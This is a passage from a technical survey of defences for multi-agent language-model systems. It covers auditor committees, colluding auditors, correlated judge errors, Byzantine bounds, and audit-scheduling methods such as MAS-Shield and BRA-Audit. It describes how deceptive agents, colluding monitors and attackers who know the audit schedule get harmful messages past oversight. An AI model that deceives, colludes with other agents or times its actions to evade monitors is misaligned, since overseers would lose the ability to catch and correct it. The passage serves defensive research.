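Wang and colleagues did test auditors against agents that try to mislead. Their teams have six working agents, one of them malicious, in each of the five standard topologies. The agents answer questions from four sets: CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning), GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and a set of simple facts written by a GPT model. Wang and colleagues report drawing 800 questions from each set, although they generated only 500 for the last. Most of the tests use Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025. The first version of the paper has five auditors, and a later version has six.

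The malicious agent is prompted to give a wrong answer and argue for it. The honest agents are prompted to consider every view and to trust other agents whose arguments are more convincing, which can include the malicious agent.

Wang and colleagues wrote four versions of the attacker. On CommonsenseQA, with no defence, the most damaging version hid errors in calm, technical reasoning and cut accuracy to about 57% on average. The least damaging version was abusive and prejudiced, and accuracy stayed near 73%. The attack that sounded most like normal work did the most harm, which agrees with Xie and colleagues' findings on wording.

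Wang and colleagues added a single auditor in a preliminary test. In another test, an auditor colluded with the attacker. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Topology | No attack | Attack, no defence | One auditor | Colluding auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 91.5 | 67.9 | 81.8 | 51.5 |
| Ring | 88.9 | 65.4 | 78.3 | 49.8 |
| Complete | 90.9 | 68.8 | 82.4 | 56.2 |
| Star | 91.8 | 68.7 | 84.6 | 59.8 |
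| Tree | 90.7 | 65.3 | 79.8 | 49.4 |
| Average | 90.7 | 67.2 | 81.4 | 53.4 |

The first two columns match the CommonsenseQA results elsewhere in the paper, so both tests apparently used only those questions. One honest auditor recovered about 60% of the performance lost to the attack. With a colluding auditor, the system scored about fourteen points lower than with no defence. Presumably the colluding auditor passed the attacker's messages and rejected correct ones, which the system then discarded.

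It is unclear what the last column measures. The first version of the paper, titled *AgentShield*, attributes these figures to "centralised" defences and names G-Safeguard, which uses a neural network to find suspicious agents in the message graph, and SupervisorAgent. A single column cannot give separate results for two systems, and the later version attributes the same figures to a single judge. The appendix does not resolve this, because it gives identical prompts for the adversarial auditor and the honest one.

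The figures for the complete MAS-Shield defence under collusion are also puzzling, because they equal the results of the main test to two decimal places in all five topologies. Either the main test already included a colluding auditor, or Wang and colleagues reused its results for the collusion test. It seems safe to conclude that a system which obeys one auditor is unprotected if that auditor colludes, but the size of the loss is poorly documented.

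### What a vote gains if auditors err independently

A committee takes the decision away from any single auditor. The simplest kind is a majority vote. Suppose a committee has an odd number $N$ of members, and each member has the same chance $p$ of passing a harmful message. The committee passes the message if more than half of its members do. If the members err independently, the chance of this is

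$$P_{\text{miss}}=\sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{N-k}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly $k$ members are wrong. With $p=0.2$ and three members, the two terms are $3\times0.2^2\times0.8=0.096$ and $0.2^3=0.008$, so the committee misses 10.4% of harmful messages. A committee of five misses 5.8%, and a committee of nine misses 2.0%. The same calculation applies to false alarms, so a vote can reduce both errors, while making a single auditor stricter cannot.

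Majority voting helps only if $p$, the probability that a message fools each auditor, is below one half, because voting makes the more likely verdict even more likely, whether it is right or wrong. If $p$ is 0.6, a committee of five passes the message 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single auditor.

This matters because some harmful messages are harder to recognise than others. Suppose each auditor still misses 20% of them overall, but nine messages in ten are fairly plain and the tenth is well made. Each auditor misses a plain message with probability 0.12 and a well-made one with probability 0.92, which gives the same average, $0.9\times0.12+0.1\times0.92=0.2$. Testing one auditor would not distinguish this case from one where every message has a 0.2 chance of being missed, but testing a committee would.

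| Committee members | Harmful messages missed, all equally hard | Harmful messages missed, one in ten well made |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.2% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.2% |

In the right-hand column, a growing committee soon catches nearly all the plain messages but still misses nearly all the well-made ones, so adding members cannot bring the miss rate below 10%. Attackers have a strong incentive to write well-made messages.

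### How much language models err together

Statisticians express this problem as an effective number of voters. Take $N$ votes that each have variance $\sigma^2$, and suppose that the errors of any two voters have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average vote is $\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr)$. The average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent votes would have variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

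$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

When $\rho=0$, nine votes count as nine independent votes. For $\rho>0$, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches a limit of $1/\rho$ as $N$ grows. In the example with well-made messages, $\rho=0.36$, so nine auditors are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones.

Measurements from real models are close to this invented case. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine language-model judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than three. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

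*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a slightly more encouraging result. Its ten open-weight judges are equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agree, so a unanimous verdict from such a committee is much weaker evidence than it looks.

Building the committee from different models seems to reduce shared errors only a little. Kim and colleagues looked at pairs of models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, the two had picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with about seven percentage points more agreement and sharing a base architecture with about eight, but most of the agreement remained without either.

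Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies and have different architectures. Choosing committee members therefore involves a trade-off, because those with the lowest miss rates are also likely to miss the same messages. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* similarly reports that shared errors persist across model families, prompt styles and training seeds.

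Still, the choice of members may matter a lot in some cases. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares pairs of models on very hard science questions. Of the questions that at least one model in a pair got wrong, it measures the share on which both gave the same wrong answer. This share ranges from 0.02 to 0.47 across four example pairs. A low share can mean that the two models have different blind spots, but it can also mean that one of them is rarely wrong. Even so, the range suggests that a developer should test how often candidate auditors make the same mistakes on sample messages, rather than rely on which companies made them.

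Forecasting shows the same pattern more strongly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, while human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula above, the three models together would be worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. These figures don't apply directly to auditors, because judging an existing message is a different task from predicting events.

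None of these measurements used messages written to deceive auditors. The correlation is unlikely to be lower for such messages, because an attacker who can try several wordings will keep the ones that fool the most models.

### Panels drawn at random, and the one-third bound

An attacker who knows which auditors will vote can focus on compromising them. *SolidWall*, an anonymous manuscript with no journal or conference listed, proposes drawing a new panel at random for every message. The draw uses cryptography to prevent an attacker from influencing it or learning the result in advance. The agents audit one another, and a program with no language model counts the votes.

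If the attacker controls $f$ of $n$ agents, and a message needs $\tau$ approvals from a panel of $m$ (here $\tau$ is a number of votes), the chance that the attacker's agents alone can approve it is

$$P_{\text{capture}}=\sum_{k=\tau}^{m}\frac{\binom{f}{k}\binom{n-f}{m-k}}{\binom{n}{m}}$$

Each term is the number of panels with exactly $k$ of the attacker's agents, divided by the number of possible panels. If 12 of 40 agents are compromised, the attacker controls the vote in 7.3% of randomly drawn four-agent panels that require three approvals, and in 0.33% of ten-agent panels that require seven.

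The manuscript's main test cannot check this formula because only one of its eight agents is an attacker, and one attacker cannot cast the three votes that approval requires. The test still shows how well honest panel members judge. Under a misinformation attack on CommonsenseQA, accuracy averaged about 87% with panels of four and 82% with a centralised defence, compared with 90% without an attack and 69% with no defence.

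Two of the five figures for the centralised defence, 81.76 and 84.62, are identical to MAS-Shield's figures for a single auditor, although the two papers describe teams of different sizes and report different accuracies without an attack. The comparisons may therefore not be independent evidence.

*SolidWall* also relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, the argument for voting given above, on the condition that the system samples its auditors independently. Random sampling stops an attacker from choosing the panel, but two copies of the same model can still err on the same messages.

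The manuscript's panels of 4, 7, 10 and 13 members need 3, 5, 7 and 9 approvals. These numbers fit a pattern from distributed computing, where $3f+1$ members can tolerate $f$ faulty ones by requiring $2f+1$ votes. Such faults are called Byzantine, meaning that a faulty member may do anything, including telling different members different things.

The one-third bound follows from a counting argument. Suppose up to $f$ of a group's $N$ members are faulty. Faulty members may stay silent, so the group must be able to decide after hearing from only $N-f$ members. But the silent members may be honest ones whose messages are late, in which case all $f$ faulty members could be among those who answered. The other $N-2f$ answers are honest, and they outnumber the faulty ones only if $N-2f>f$, or $N>3f$, so fewer than a third of the members may be faulty.

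MAS-Shield adopts this limit for its auditors, so a committee of five or six can tolerate one unreliable auditor. The limit is stricter than a plain majority vote requires. If a trusted program collects every vote, the honest auditors only need to outnumber the faulty ones ($N>2f$).

Either limit protects the result only if the remaining members are right. The Byzantine guarantee ensures that honest members reach the same decision, but they can all agree on something false. Auditors also read untrusted text, yet Wang and colleagues assume that honest agents are immune to outside tampering. In their security argument, they also assume that an honest majority will recognise a bad message.

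A small calculation shows how much this assumption hides. Take five auditors who each miss 20% of harmful messages independently, and let one of them collude with the attacker. One in five is within the one-third bound. The colluder always votes to pass the message, so it gets through if at least two of the four honest auditors miss it:

$$1-0.8^4-4\times0.2\times0.8^3\approx0.18$$

With one colluder, the committee's miss rate rises from 5.8% to 18%, hardly better than that of one honest auditor. If each honest auditor missed only 5%, the committee would miss 1.4% despite the colluder. The bound on the number of faulty members is therefore of little use in judging safety without knowing how often honest members err, and how often they err together. The bound allows two faulty members in a committee of nine, but in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* all nine judges failed together on about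 one item in twenty.

### Debate, peer inspection and their price

In a debate, the members read one another's arguments and revise their answers over several rounds. If only one of five auditors has looked up the Nordal's certificate, the other four will outvote it in a simple vote, but in a debate it can show them what it found. However, members who read one another's arguments no longer judge independently, so a mistake stated confidently can spread through the committee much as the planted claim spread through the working agents.

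In PeerGuard, a 2025 design, the working agents inspect one another's reasoning in every round, without a separate committee. This puts a check close to each message, but every agent has to audit others as well as do its own task.

Wang, Lin and colleagues compared these defences on AgentsNet, a benchmark in which networked agents must coordinate, for example by electing a leader or choosing colours so that no two neighbours match. They told 20% of the agents to sabotage the task. The comparison also includes AuditAgent, which audits round by round. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the token counts cover the whole run, including the agents' own work.

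| Condition | Score | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.816 | 26.7 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.441 | 39.5 |
| Attack, AuditAgent | 0.714 | 48.4 |
| Attack, PeerGuard | 0.836 | 65.8 |
| Attack, debate | 0.866 | 76.1 |

The attack alone raised token use by almost half. AuditAgent recovered about 73% of the score lost to the attack, using 8,900 more tokens than the attacked system used with no defence. PeerGuard used 26,300 more and debate 36,600 more, which brought debate's total to nearly three times that of the system when not under attack.

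Both PeerGuard and debate scored higher under attack than the undefended system did without an attack. A defence that only removed the effects of the attack could at best match the undefended system's score. Some of the gain probably comes from extra discussion, which would improve the agents' answers even without an attack. Separating the two effects would require running PeerGuard and debate without malicious agents, and the comparison doesn't include that condition.

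The gap between debate and PeerGuard is also less certain than it looks when scores are given to three decimals. On two of the five tasks, reaching consensus and electing a leader, every score is a multiple of 1/27, which is consistent with 27 runs per method (three network sizes, three topologies and three repeats). If so, debate beat PeerGuard by one run on consensus and by two on leader election.

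The ranking was the same on two other tests. On logic puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy under attack was 39% with no defence, 81% with AuditAgent, 89% with PeerGuard and 93% with debate. AuditAgent used about 7,500 tokens per puzzle, PeerGuard 10,100 and debate 13,800. On an open-ended task in which agents develop research ideas, debate scored 0.925 to PeerGuard's 0.908 and used 28% more tokens.

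Running time can grow more slowly than token use because committee members can work in parallel. In Wang and colleagues' MAS-Shield tests with six agents, majority voting added 48.0% to the running time when no agent was malicious and 46.7% when some were. The increases are similar because the vote takes place whether or not there is an attack.

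## Choosing which agents and moments to audit

Auditing only the finished product takes less work than auditing every message, but it catches errors later. In the hospital example, one auditor would read the editor's report, after the analyst, the writer and the editor had all built on the false claim about the Nordal 300. Even a correct alarm would come after most of the work was done, and the report would no longer show where the claim came from. Auditing every message would catch the error earlier, but it uses more tokens and raises more false alarms, even in runs without an attacker.

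Auditing only some messages makes sense if some matter more than others. In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) tested this with small teams of agents that decide on refunds and repairs, where each agent sees only the records its role requires. They replaced the messages on one channel at a time with plausible falsehoods and checked whether a correct decision became wrong. The most dangerous fifth of the channels accounted for 59% of the successful attacks.

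They then added a detector that blocks claims the receiver's other evidence doesn't support. Monitoring every channel prevented 34.0% of attacks, while monitoring a well-chosen fifth of them prevented 32.2%. The smaller deployment also disrupted ordinary work less, with 93.3% accuracy when there was no attack, compared with 90.9% for the full deployment.

### Scoring agents by their position

In MAS-Shield, Wang and colleagues choose agents by their position in the message graph. They call this Critical Agent Selection, and it combines three standard measures of centrality:

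$$D(i)=\sum_{j}A_{ij},\qquad B(i)=\sum_{s\neq i\neq t}\frac{\sigma_{st}(i)}{\sigma_{st}},\qquad C(i)=\frac{n-1}{\sum_{j\neq i}d(i,j)}$$

Degree centrality $D(i)$ is the number of agents connected to agent $i$. Betweenness centrality $B(i)$ measures how often agent $i$ lies on the shortest routes between two others. For each pair $s$ and $t$, $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest routes between them, and $\sigma_{st}(i)$ is the number of those routes that pass through $i$. Closeness centrality $C(i)$ is high if agent $i$ can reach the others in few steps, and $d(i,j)$ is the number of steps from $i$ to $j$.

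An agent's score is a weighted sum of the three terms, and the auditors concentrate on the top share $\tau$ of agents, which Wang and colleagues set to 0.3. The first version of the paper has a fourth term that combines a language model's rating of the agent's role in the task with the agent's recent audit record, so agents that failed recent audits rank higher.

In a star of six agents with all weights equal to one, the hub is connected to five agents, so $D=5$. It lies on the only route between each of the ten pairs of outer agents, so $B=10$. It reaches every other agent in one step, so $C=5/5=1$, and its score is $5+10+1=16$. An outer agent has one connection, lies between no pair of agents, and needs one step to reach the hub and two to reach each of the other four, so its score is $1+0+5/9\approx1.56$. Auditing thirty per cent of the six agents means auditing one or two, depending on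 how 1.8 is rounded. The hub is always audited, and a second agent would have to be chosen from the five outer agents, which all have the same score.

The hub is a sensible agent to audit because a notice planted there reached every agent in Xie and colleagues' tests. *BlindGuard* (2025) presents a detector that cuts off the outgoing messages of suspicious agents, and reports that containing a compromised hub immediately protects most of the outer agents. But in one run the detector flagged a harmless hub and stopped it from passing on anything. A false alarm therefore probably does more harm at the hub than anywhere else.

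This method works less well on the hospital's chain. If we ignore the direction of the arrows, the summariser and the analyst score about 8.6 each, the reader and the writer about 6.5, and the manager and the editor about 1.3. With two audits, the auditors would check the summariser and the analyst. Nobody would check the editor, who delivers the report, so an error by the writer or the editor would reach the hospital unseen.

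In an ablation that also included full auditing, Wang and colleagues compared their selection with a random choice of agents. Their selection was clearly better on the star, the chain and the tree, but only slightly better on the ring and the complete graph. Every agent in a ring or a complete graph has the same position, so the formulas give them all equal centrality scores, and choosing by score amounts to choosing at random.

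The pseudocode leaves some doubt about how many agents the method audits. The text describes $\tau$ as the share of agents selected, so $\tau=0.3$ should select one or two of six. But the pseudocode compares each score with a quantile of all the scores. Since 30% of the scores fall below the 0.3 quantile, a literal reading selects about the top 70%, or four of six. This is probably a notation error, but if the experiments ran the pseudocode as written, the results are for a system that audits most of its agents.

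Wang and colleagues justify auditing only the top 25–30% by citing research on complex networks, in which a few nodes typically have most of the importance. This may hold for networks with thousands of nodes, but it is little evidence that importance is similarly concentrated in a chain of six agents.

### When a clean verdict clears earlier work

In the first version of the paper, the auditors trace the information flowing into each selected agent back to the previous selected agent or the start of the task, and verify every output along the way. In the hospital's chain, auditing the summariser and the analyst would also require checking the manager and the reader. That makes four of the six outputs, so the saving is much smaller than auditing 30% of the agents ($\tau=0.3$) suggests.

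A rule called Benign Path Pruning avoids extra auditing. If a selected agent's output passes its audit, the system treats everything upstream of that agent as clean. The rule assumes that any harm upstream would show in the selected agent's output.

This assumption fails in the hospital example. Suppose the analyst drops the Nordal from the comparison without mentioning a certificate and recommends another refrigerator on price and capacity. The auditor sees a sensible comparison and passes it. Under the rule, this verdict also clears the summariser and the reader, so the auditor doesn't check the notes, where it might have questioned the explicitly stated false claim.

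Auditing a selected agent can also miss harm that occurs earlier in the run and never reaches that agent. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a real case from a healthcare system. A scheduling agent returned a harmless appointment confirmation, but it had already sent the patient's complete medical record to a verification agent. An auditor that saw only the confirmation would have cleared the whole run.

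Such cases were common in their tests, which measured privacy leaks rather than injections. Sensitive data leaked somewhere in 68.9% of multi-agent runs but appeared in the final output in only 27.2%. El Yagoubi and colleagues write that output-only audits miss 41.7% of violations, but this figure is the difference between those two percentages, so it is a share of all runs. Output-only audits would miss about 60% of the runs that leaked. They define a leak strictly, as any sensitive data that the receiving agent did not need for its task.

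The rule is more reasonable when all that matters is whether the final answer is right, as in Wang and colleagues' tests. If the selected agent answers a multiple-choice question correctly, an earlier mistake on the same path probably did no harm. Accuracy on such questions therefore doesn't measure how often the rule clears a message it shouldn't.

### What the graph leaves out

Li and colleagues' refund teams provide an independent test of how much one can learn about danger from the graph. The researchers made two rankings of the channels. One used six features of the graph, such as how many shortest routes run through a channel. The other added two measurements from runs without an attack. For these, the researchers either removed a channel or replaced its messages with empty filler, and recorded how much accuracy fell.

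| Ranking | Successful attacks covered by the top 10% of channels | By the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.5% | 22.0% |
| Graph only | 16.9% | 24.9% |
| Graph and test runs | 33.9% | 42.9% |

At the 10% level, even a perfect ranking based on the attack results would have covered only 39.6%, so the combined ranking did well. The graph alone was barely better than chance. (Random choice covers more than 10% because the number of channels is rounded up, and one channel is already a quarter of a five-agent chain.)

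This result does not directly contradict the ablation in MAS-Shield, because Li and colleagues rank channels, not agents. Every channel in a star network connects to the hub, so the network's structure barely distinguishes one channel from another, but it clearly distinguishes the hub from the other agents. The two groups do disagree about how an agent's connections affect risk. MAS-Shield gives well-connected agents higher priority because their errors can spread widely. Li and colleagues treat many connections at either end of a channel as a sign of lower risk, because well-connected agents can check the messages they receive against other sources.

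The graph also doesn't show which agents an outsider can reach. In the hospital, only the reader opens web pages, yet it has a lower centrality score than the summariser and the analyst. In Li and colleagues' tests, corrupting messages between internal agents did the most damage, succeeding about 70% of the time in the ring, but the attacker must control an agent or the connection. Attacks through channels that outsiders can reach more easily succeeded 5% to 18% of the time. Among these, messages from the database agent did more harm than messages from the agent that talks to customers, because the other agents treated database reports as facts.

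These results come from small open models and a task in which each agent holds information that the others lack. When all agents saw the same question, far fewer attacks succeeded and choosing channels mattered less.

### Choosing audit points by unchecked exposure

BRA-Audit, which three of the MAS-Shield researchers helped to write, also accounts for time. Before each round, the scheduler chooses which outputs an auditor will check, using a graph of outputs instead of agents. An arrow from $u$ to $v$ means that output $v$ used output $u$.

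Each output $u$ gets a weight $w(u)$, equal to its audit gap multiplied by its downstream reach. The audit gap is the number of rounds since an auditor last checked the agent that produced $u$. The downstream reach is the number of outputs that depend on $u$, directly or indirectly, plus one for $u$ itself. The weight is therefore highest when many outputs depend on $u$ and nobody has checked the agent that produced it for a long time.

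Let $S$ be a set of audit points. The unchecked context of an output $v$, written $\mathrm{Ctx}(v\mid S)$, contains $v$ itself and every earlier output that can reach $v$ along at least one path without an audit point on the way. Wang and colleagues define the total exposure as

$$J(S)=\sum_{v}\ \sum_{u\in\mathrm{Ctx}(v\mid S)}w(u)$$

An unchecked output counts once for every later output that inherits it. The scheduler greedily picks the audit point that reduces $J$ the most, recalculates, and repeats until the budget is used up. The budget is a share $r$ of the candidate points, rounded down.

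In a chain of four agents that each produce one output, all with an audit gap of one, the weights equal the downstream reach.

| Agent | Weight | Unchecked context, no audits | Exposure | Reduction in $J$ if audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 7 | 14 |
| 3 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10 | 0 |

Without audits, $J=4+7+9+10=30$. Auditing agent 1 removes its weight of 4 from the contexts of each of the three agents after it, which reduces $J$ by 12. Auditing agent 2 removes $4+3=7$ from the contexts of both agents 3 and 4, which reduces $J$ by 14. Auditing agent 3 removes 9 from agent 4's context, and auditing agent 4 removes nothing because no output comes after it. The scheduler therefore chooses agent 2.

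If the budget allows a second audit, the scheduler calculates the reductions again. Auditing agent 3 would now remove only 2, because the audit of agent 2 has already dealt with most of agent 3's context. Auditing agent 1 would remove 4, so the scheduler selects it next.

The audit gap changes the choice over time. If the same chain runs for another round after a single audit of agent 2, the other three agents have a gap of two. Auditing agent 1 would now reduce $J$ by 24 and auditing agent 2 would reduce it by 22, so the scheduler switches to agent 1. With one audit per round, the scheduler would alternate between these two agents for the first four rounds and would not audit agent 3 until at least the fifth.

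The last agent in a chain would never be audited this way, even though the user receives its output. Wang and colleagues therefore always audit the agent that produces the final result in the last round, and this audit counts towards the budget. With four candidates and $r=0.4$, the budget is one audit per round ($0.4\times4=1.6$, rounded down), so the last round's only audit is of that agent.

In BRA-Audit, the auditor reads everything that leads to the audit point, back to the previous audit points on each branch. In the hospital's six-agent chain with equal gaps, the scheduler would choose the summariser, and the auditor would read the reader's notes as well as the summary. This is a definite improvement on Benign Path Pruning, which clears the notes unread. BRA-Audit also handles side routes correctly. If the writer received the notes directly, the notes would stay in the writer's unchecked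 context even after the summary had passed its audit.

A mistake by the auditor is still harmful, because an output that passes counts as trusted for the rest of the round, and later auditors stop reading when they reach it. If the auditor accepted the claim about the certificate, the next auditor would start from a summary that already contains that claim. The formula for $J$ has no term for the auditor's miss rate, which amounts to assuming that audited outputs are safe. It also has no term for how easily an attacker can reach each agent.

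### What a limited budget achieves

On the AgentsNet coordination tasks, BRA-Audit raised the score under attack from 0.441 to 0.821, about the same as the score without an attack (0.816). It used 54,500 tokens per run, 17.2% fewer than PeerGuard and 28.4% fewer than debate, but both scored higher.

The pattern was similar on the BIG-Bench Hard logic puzzles and the research task. On all three tests, BRA-Audit used 17.2% to 40.6% fewer tokens than PeerGuard and debate but scored lower than both. On the puzzles, it was substantially less accurate than debate (86.0% against 93.3%). TrinityGuard, which assigns monitors in advance, matched BRA-Audit's accuracy on the puzzles with 2% more tokens but did worse on the other two tests.

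These percentages include the agents' own work, so they understate the saving on the defence itself. On AgentsNet, BRA-Audit used 15,000 more tokens than the attacked system with no defence, an increase 43% smaller than PeerGuard's.

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of points audited. The scores below come from runs under attack, and the false alarm rates come from clean runs. Tokens are in thousands per run.

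| Share audited | Puzzles: score | Tokens | False alarms | Research: score | Tokens | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.760 | 6.9 | 0% | 0.757 | 33.2 | 0% |
| 0.4, random points | 0.820 | 8.0 | – | 0.821 | 37.4 | – |
| 0.4, BRA-Audit | 0.860 | 8.2 | 4.7% | 0.902 | 38.5 | 6.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.873 | 9.6 | – | 0.906 | 42.9 | – |
| 1.0 | 0.893 | 11.3 | 12.0% | 0.897 | 46.8 | 16.0% |

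Going from 0.4 to full auditing raised the puzzle score by about three points, did not improve the research score, and more than doubled the false alarm rate on both tasks. Total token use rose more slowly than audit token use, because earlier detection left less work to redo. The zeros in the first row are encouraging but come from small samples. With no false alarms in 150 puzzles, the true rate could still be around 2%.

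The two rows for a share of 0.4 show that most of the benefit comes from auditing some of the intermediate work at all. On the puzzles, random audit points raised the score from 0.393 with no defence to 0.820, about 91% of the recovery achieved with BRA-Audit's choice of points. On the research task, random points achieved about 85% of that recovery. Choosing the points well improves the score further and adds almost no overhead.

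The audit gap seems to matter more than downstream reach, the other part of the weight. Removing the audit gap lowered the AgentsNet score from 0.821 to 0.758, while removing downstream reach lowered it to 0.793. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the shape of the graph alone is a weak guide, although neither result rules out that position matters a lot in a particular system, such as a star.

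### Attackers who know the schedule

Both methods apply fixed rules, so an attacker who knows the graph and the audit history could work out which agents the auditors will check next. Wang and colleagues' tests don't show whether an attacker could time false claims around the audits.

Li and colleagues tested this with their own ranking. In star, chain and ring networks, they let the defender protect two channels and the attacker corrupt three. When the attacker targeted the highest-ranked channels without knowing which were protected, 9.2% of attacks succeeded. When the attacker knew which channels were protected and avoided them, 58.3% succeeded.

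Drawing the two protected channels at random from the top four before each run lowered the success rate of the attacker who understood the ranking to 47.8%, but raised the less informed attacker's rate from 9.2% to 12.8%. Drawing from all channels worked less well against both attackers than drawing from the top four.

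## Screening cheaply and escalating doubtful messages to a committee

Choosing audit points carefully leaves fewer messages to audit, but each audit still takes a lot of computation if a full committee does it. MAS-Shield, which Wang and colleagues first released in November 2025 as AgentShield, first uses small models to decide whether a message needs the committee.

### One message through both stages

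Suppose the hospital's system audits the summariser, which has just written that the Nordal 300 lost its safety certificate in March. The system draws $m$ sentries at random from a pool of auditors (three of six in the current version of the paper). Each sentry reads the task and the summary, then answers "pass" or "escalate" without writing any reasoning.

If all the sentries pass the summary, the analyst receives it and no stronger model examines it. If even one sentry answers "escalate", a committee of $N$ stronger auditors examines the summary in more detail and decides by majority vote. The final verdict is

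$$\hat y=\begin{cases}\text{safe} & \text{if all } m \text{ sentries pass the message}\\ \text{majority vote of the } N \text{ auditors} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A sentry can't block a message. It can only force a vote, and the committee then decides without counting the sentries' answers.

Wang and colleagues assume that an attacker may control some of the auditors, though fewer than a third, and can't predict which ones will be drawn as sentries. A compromised sentry can't get a harmful message through on its own, because any honest sentry that notices the problem can call the committee. But it could escalate every message it screens. With three sentries drawn from a pool of six, a single compromised auditor would screen half of the messages and could send all of those to the committee. This need not make the verdicts worse, but it would remove much of the saving from screening.

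### Why the two stages follow different rules

The first-stage rule allows many false alarms in order to reduce misses. If a sentry wrongly escalates a message, the system loses the time of one committee vote, but nobody looks again at a message that the sentries wrongly pass.

Suppose three sentries each miss 20% of harmful messages and escalate 4% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If any one sentry can escalate a message, the group misses 0.8% of harmful messages ($0.2^3$) and escalates 11.5% of harmless ones ($1-0.96^3$). A majority vote would escalate fewer than 1% of harmless messages but miss 10.4% of harmful ones.

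The committee's job is to reduce false alarms by clearing harmless messages that the sentries escalated. It can't reduce misses, because it reviews only escalated messages, and it adds a miss whenever it clears a harmful one. If it wrongly clears 10% of the harmful messages it receives, the miss rate in the example rises from 0.8% to 10.7%.

*Agentic Security* (2026) describes the same trade-off in automated penetration testing, where a second model reviews the findings of a first. If the two stages err independently, their detection rates are multiplied together, and so are their false alarm rates. Two stages that each catch 90% of real problems and wrongly flag 10% of harmless cases would together catch 81% and wrongly flag 1%. The benefit shrinks as the second stage repeats more of the first stage's mistakes, and disappears if it repeats them all. According to *Agentic Security*, this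 tends to happen when both stages use models from the same family with different prompts.

In most of the MAS-Shield tests, the sentries ran on Qwen-3-14B and the main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the two stages probably came from different model families. But the three sentries seem to have been copies of one model. In the example above, three sentries that always agreed would miss 20% of harmful messages, the same as one sentry. In Wang and colleagues' security analysis, the chance of an undetected bad output falls exponentially as $m$ grows, but this requires sentries that err more or less independently.

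### Whether a small model can judge a larger one

Wang and colleagues justify the small sentries with two ideas from earlier research. One is that checking an answer generally takes less work than producing one. The other, called weak-to-strong generalisation, is that a weaker model can usefully supervise a stronger one.

Checking takes less computation if the checker writes almost nothing. *CAITLYN* (2026), a two-tier detector of injected instructions, takes this further than MAS-Shield. Its model-based checks return only a status code and a confidence score. Each request also begins with exactly the same text, so the model's provider can reuse its earlier processing of that text.

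A short answer isn't necessarily a good one, though. A completed sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but checking a school mathematics answer may mean working through the whole problem. Checking the claim about the certificate is harder than making it, because the sentry would have to look it up.

Weak-to-strong generalisation fits sentries less well than its name suggests. The research is about training, in which a strong model learns from a weak model's labels and can come to outperform it. A sentry's answer takes effect immediately, and no stronger model learns from it or corrects it if the answer is "pass".

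Wang and colleagues' own test of different sentries is better evidence. They used school mathematics questions from GSM8K, on which the teams averaged 78.7% without an attack and 60.6% under attack with no defence. The figures below are averages over the five topologies, and the numbers in the Qwen names are parameter counts in billions.

| Sentry model | Accuracy under attack | Share of lost accuracy recovered |
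|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 71.7% | 61% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 73.7% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.9% | 79% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 76.7% | 89% |

Even the smallest sentry helped a lot, so a modest form of the second idea holds. But the unrecovered share of the loss fell from 39% with the 4B model to 11% with the 14B model, as one would expect if most of the remaining harm came from messages that the sentries passed. A developer who uses smaller sentries to save money will probably miss more attacks.

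Training a sentry may improve it more than making it larger. The trained 7B auditor in the AgentForesight tests outscored much larger general-purpose models. Wang and colleagues also suggest replacing general-purpose sentries with specialised ones, but they have not tested this.

### Accuracy under attack

In the main test, the researchers mixed several types of attack. These are again averages over the five topologies.

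| Questions | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, MAS-Shield | Share of lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 90.7% | 67.2% | 89.7% | 95% |
| MMLU | 77.5% | 60.4% | 74.9% | 85% |
| GSM8K | 78.7% | 60.6% | 76.7% | 89% |
| Simple facts | 98.6% | 68.9% | 97.2% | 95% |

Across all twenty combinations of questions and topology, the attack reduced accuracy by 22.1 points and MAS-Shield restored 20.4, or 92% of the loss. (Wang and colleagues give 21.4 and 19.8 points in their text, which differ slightly from their table but give nearly the same percentage.) On CommonsenseQA, the single honest auditor in their preliminary test recovered only about 60%.

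The defence recovered less on MMLU and GSM8K, where the teams also made more mistakes without an attack. Auditors can probably recognise a wrong answer more easily when they know the right one, so a defence will look better when tested on easy questions than on hard ones.

The defence reduced the effect of the attack's wording but did not eliminate it. On CommonsenseQA, defended teams scored 87.5% against the attacker that hid its errors in calm technical reasoning and 90.3% against the abusive one. The calm attacker lowered their score by 3.3 points, and the abusive one by 0.4.

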